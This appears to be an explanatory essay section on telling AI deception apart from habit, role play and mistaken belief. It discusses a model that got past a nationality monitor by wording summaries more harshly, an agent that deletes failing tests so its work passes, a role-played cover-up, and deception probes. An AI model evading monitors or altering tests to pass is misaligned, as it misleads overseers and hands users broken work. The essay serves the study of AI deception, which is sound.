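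Much misleading behaviour requires no view of what anyone else believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that is evidence of habit. Smith and colleagues suspect that many machines also mislead out of habit. In one experiment they discuss, a model summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues also think that models that alter tests to pass them are probably showing a trained reflex. That is a sensible first guess about Nadia's agent, though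 the empty tests with the old names would count against it.

Role play makes labelling harder still. In one set of test cases, the model is given the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The scoring rules count this answer as dishonest, although an author who writes a liar's lines isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

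A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, then saying so was an honest mistake. By contrast, models playing characters like the secret service agent almost always dropped the role when told to stop.

These doubts apply to the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested on a model that hid insider trading. The instructions cast the model as a trading program called Alpha, so the probe may have detected a model playing a deceiver. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet show that such a detector works on real deception, not that it must fail.

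They use Dennett to explain the difficulty. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and its only actions in a conversation are more words. Agents that use tools give observers more evidence, since what they do may contradict what they say. Investigators of real incidents in 2026 also ascribed motives to such agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know the "motives" for agents' misbehaviour, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined one case.

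### Does the machine's own answer count?

Nadia could ask the agent why it deleted the test. For Anscombe, the man at the pump doesn't need to watch his arms to know that he is pumping water. But if Nadia gives a new copy of the model a record of the work and asks for the reason, the copy has to infer it from the record, as she would. Its answer may be correct, but it is an interpretation of what another copy did. Even in the original conversation, the agent may be reading its earlier messages and offering a plausible explanation.

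Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence. According to Thompson, Anscombe held that a series of "Why?" questions traces an agent's reasoning in reverse. The agent might have reasoned that Nadia would accept the work if the tests passed, that they would pass if the failing test were gone, and that it should therefore delete that test. If asked why it deleted the test, it should then say that it wanted the tests to pass. If asked why it wanted that, it should say that it wanted Nadia to accept the work.

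Smith and colleagues think that when a current model writes that it intends to deceive someone, researchers can generally label the case as deception. But written reasoning may be inaccurate, as Chalmers warned, so reasoning that doesn't mention deception doesn't show that the model was honest. A detector tested only on models that write out their plans might also miss those that don't. Researchers can check whether the reasoning affected the model's behavior by changing it. If they remove the sentence about Nadia accepting the work and the agent still deletes the test every time, that sentence was probably not its reason.

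The agent's next actions can help show whether its answer was true. Suppose it tells Nadia it deleted the test because the test was out of date. If she shows it that the test is still needed, and it restores the test and goes back to the refund code, she has some reason to accept the answer. If it agrees with her and then deletes the next test that fails, she should look for another explanation.
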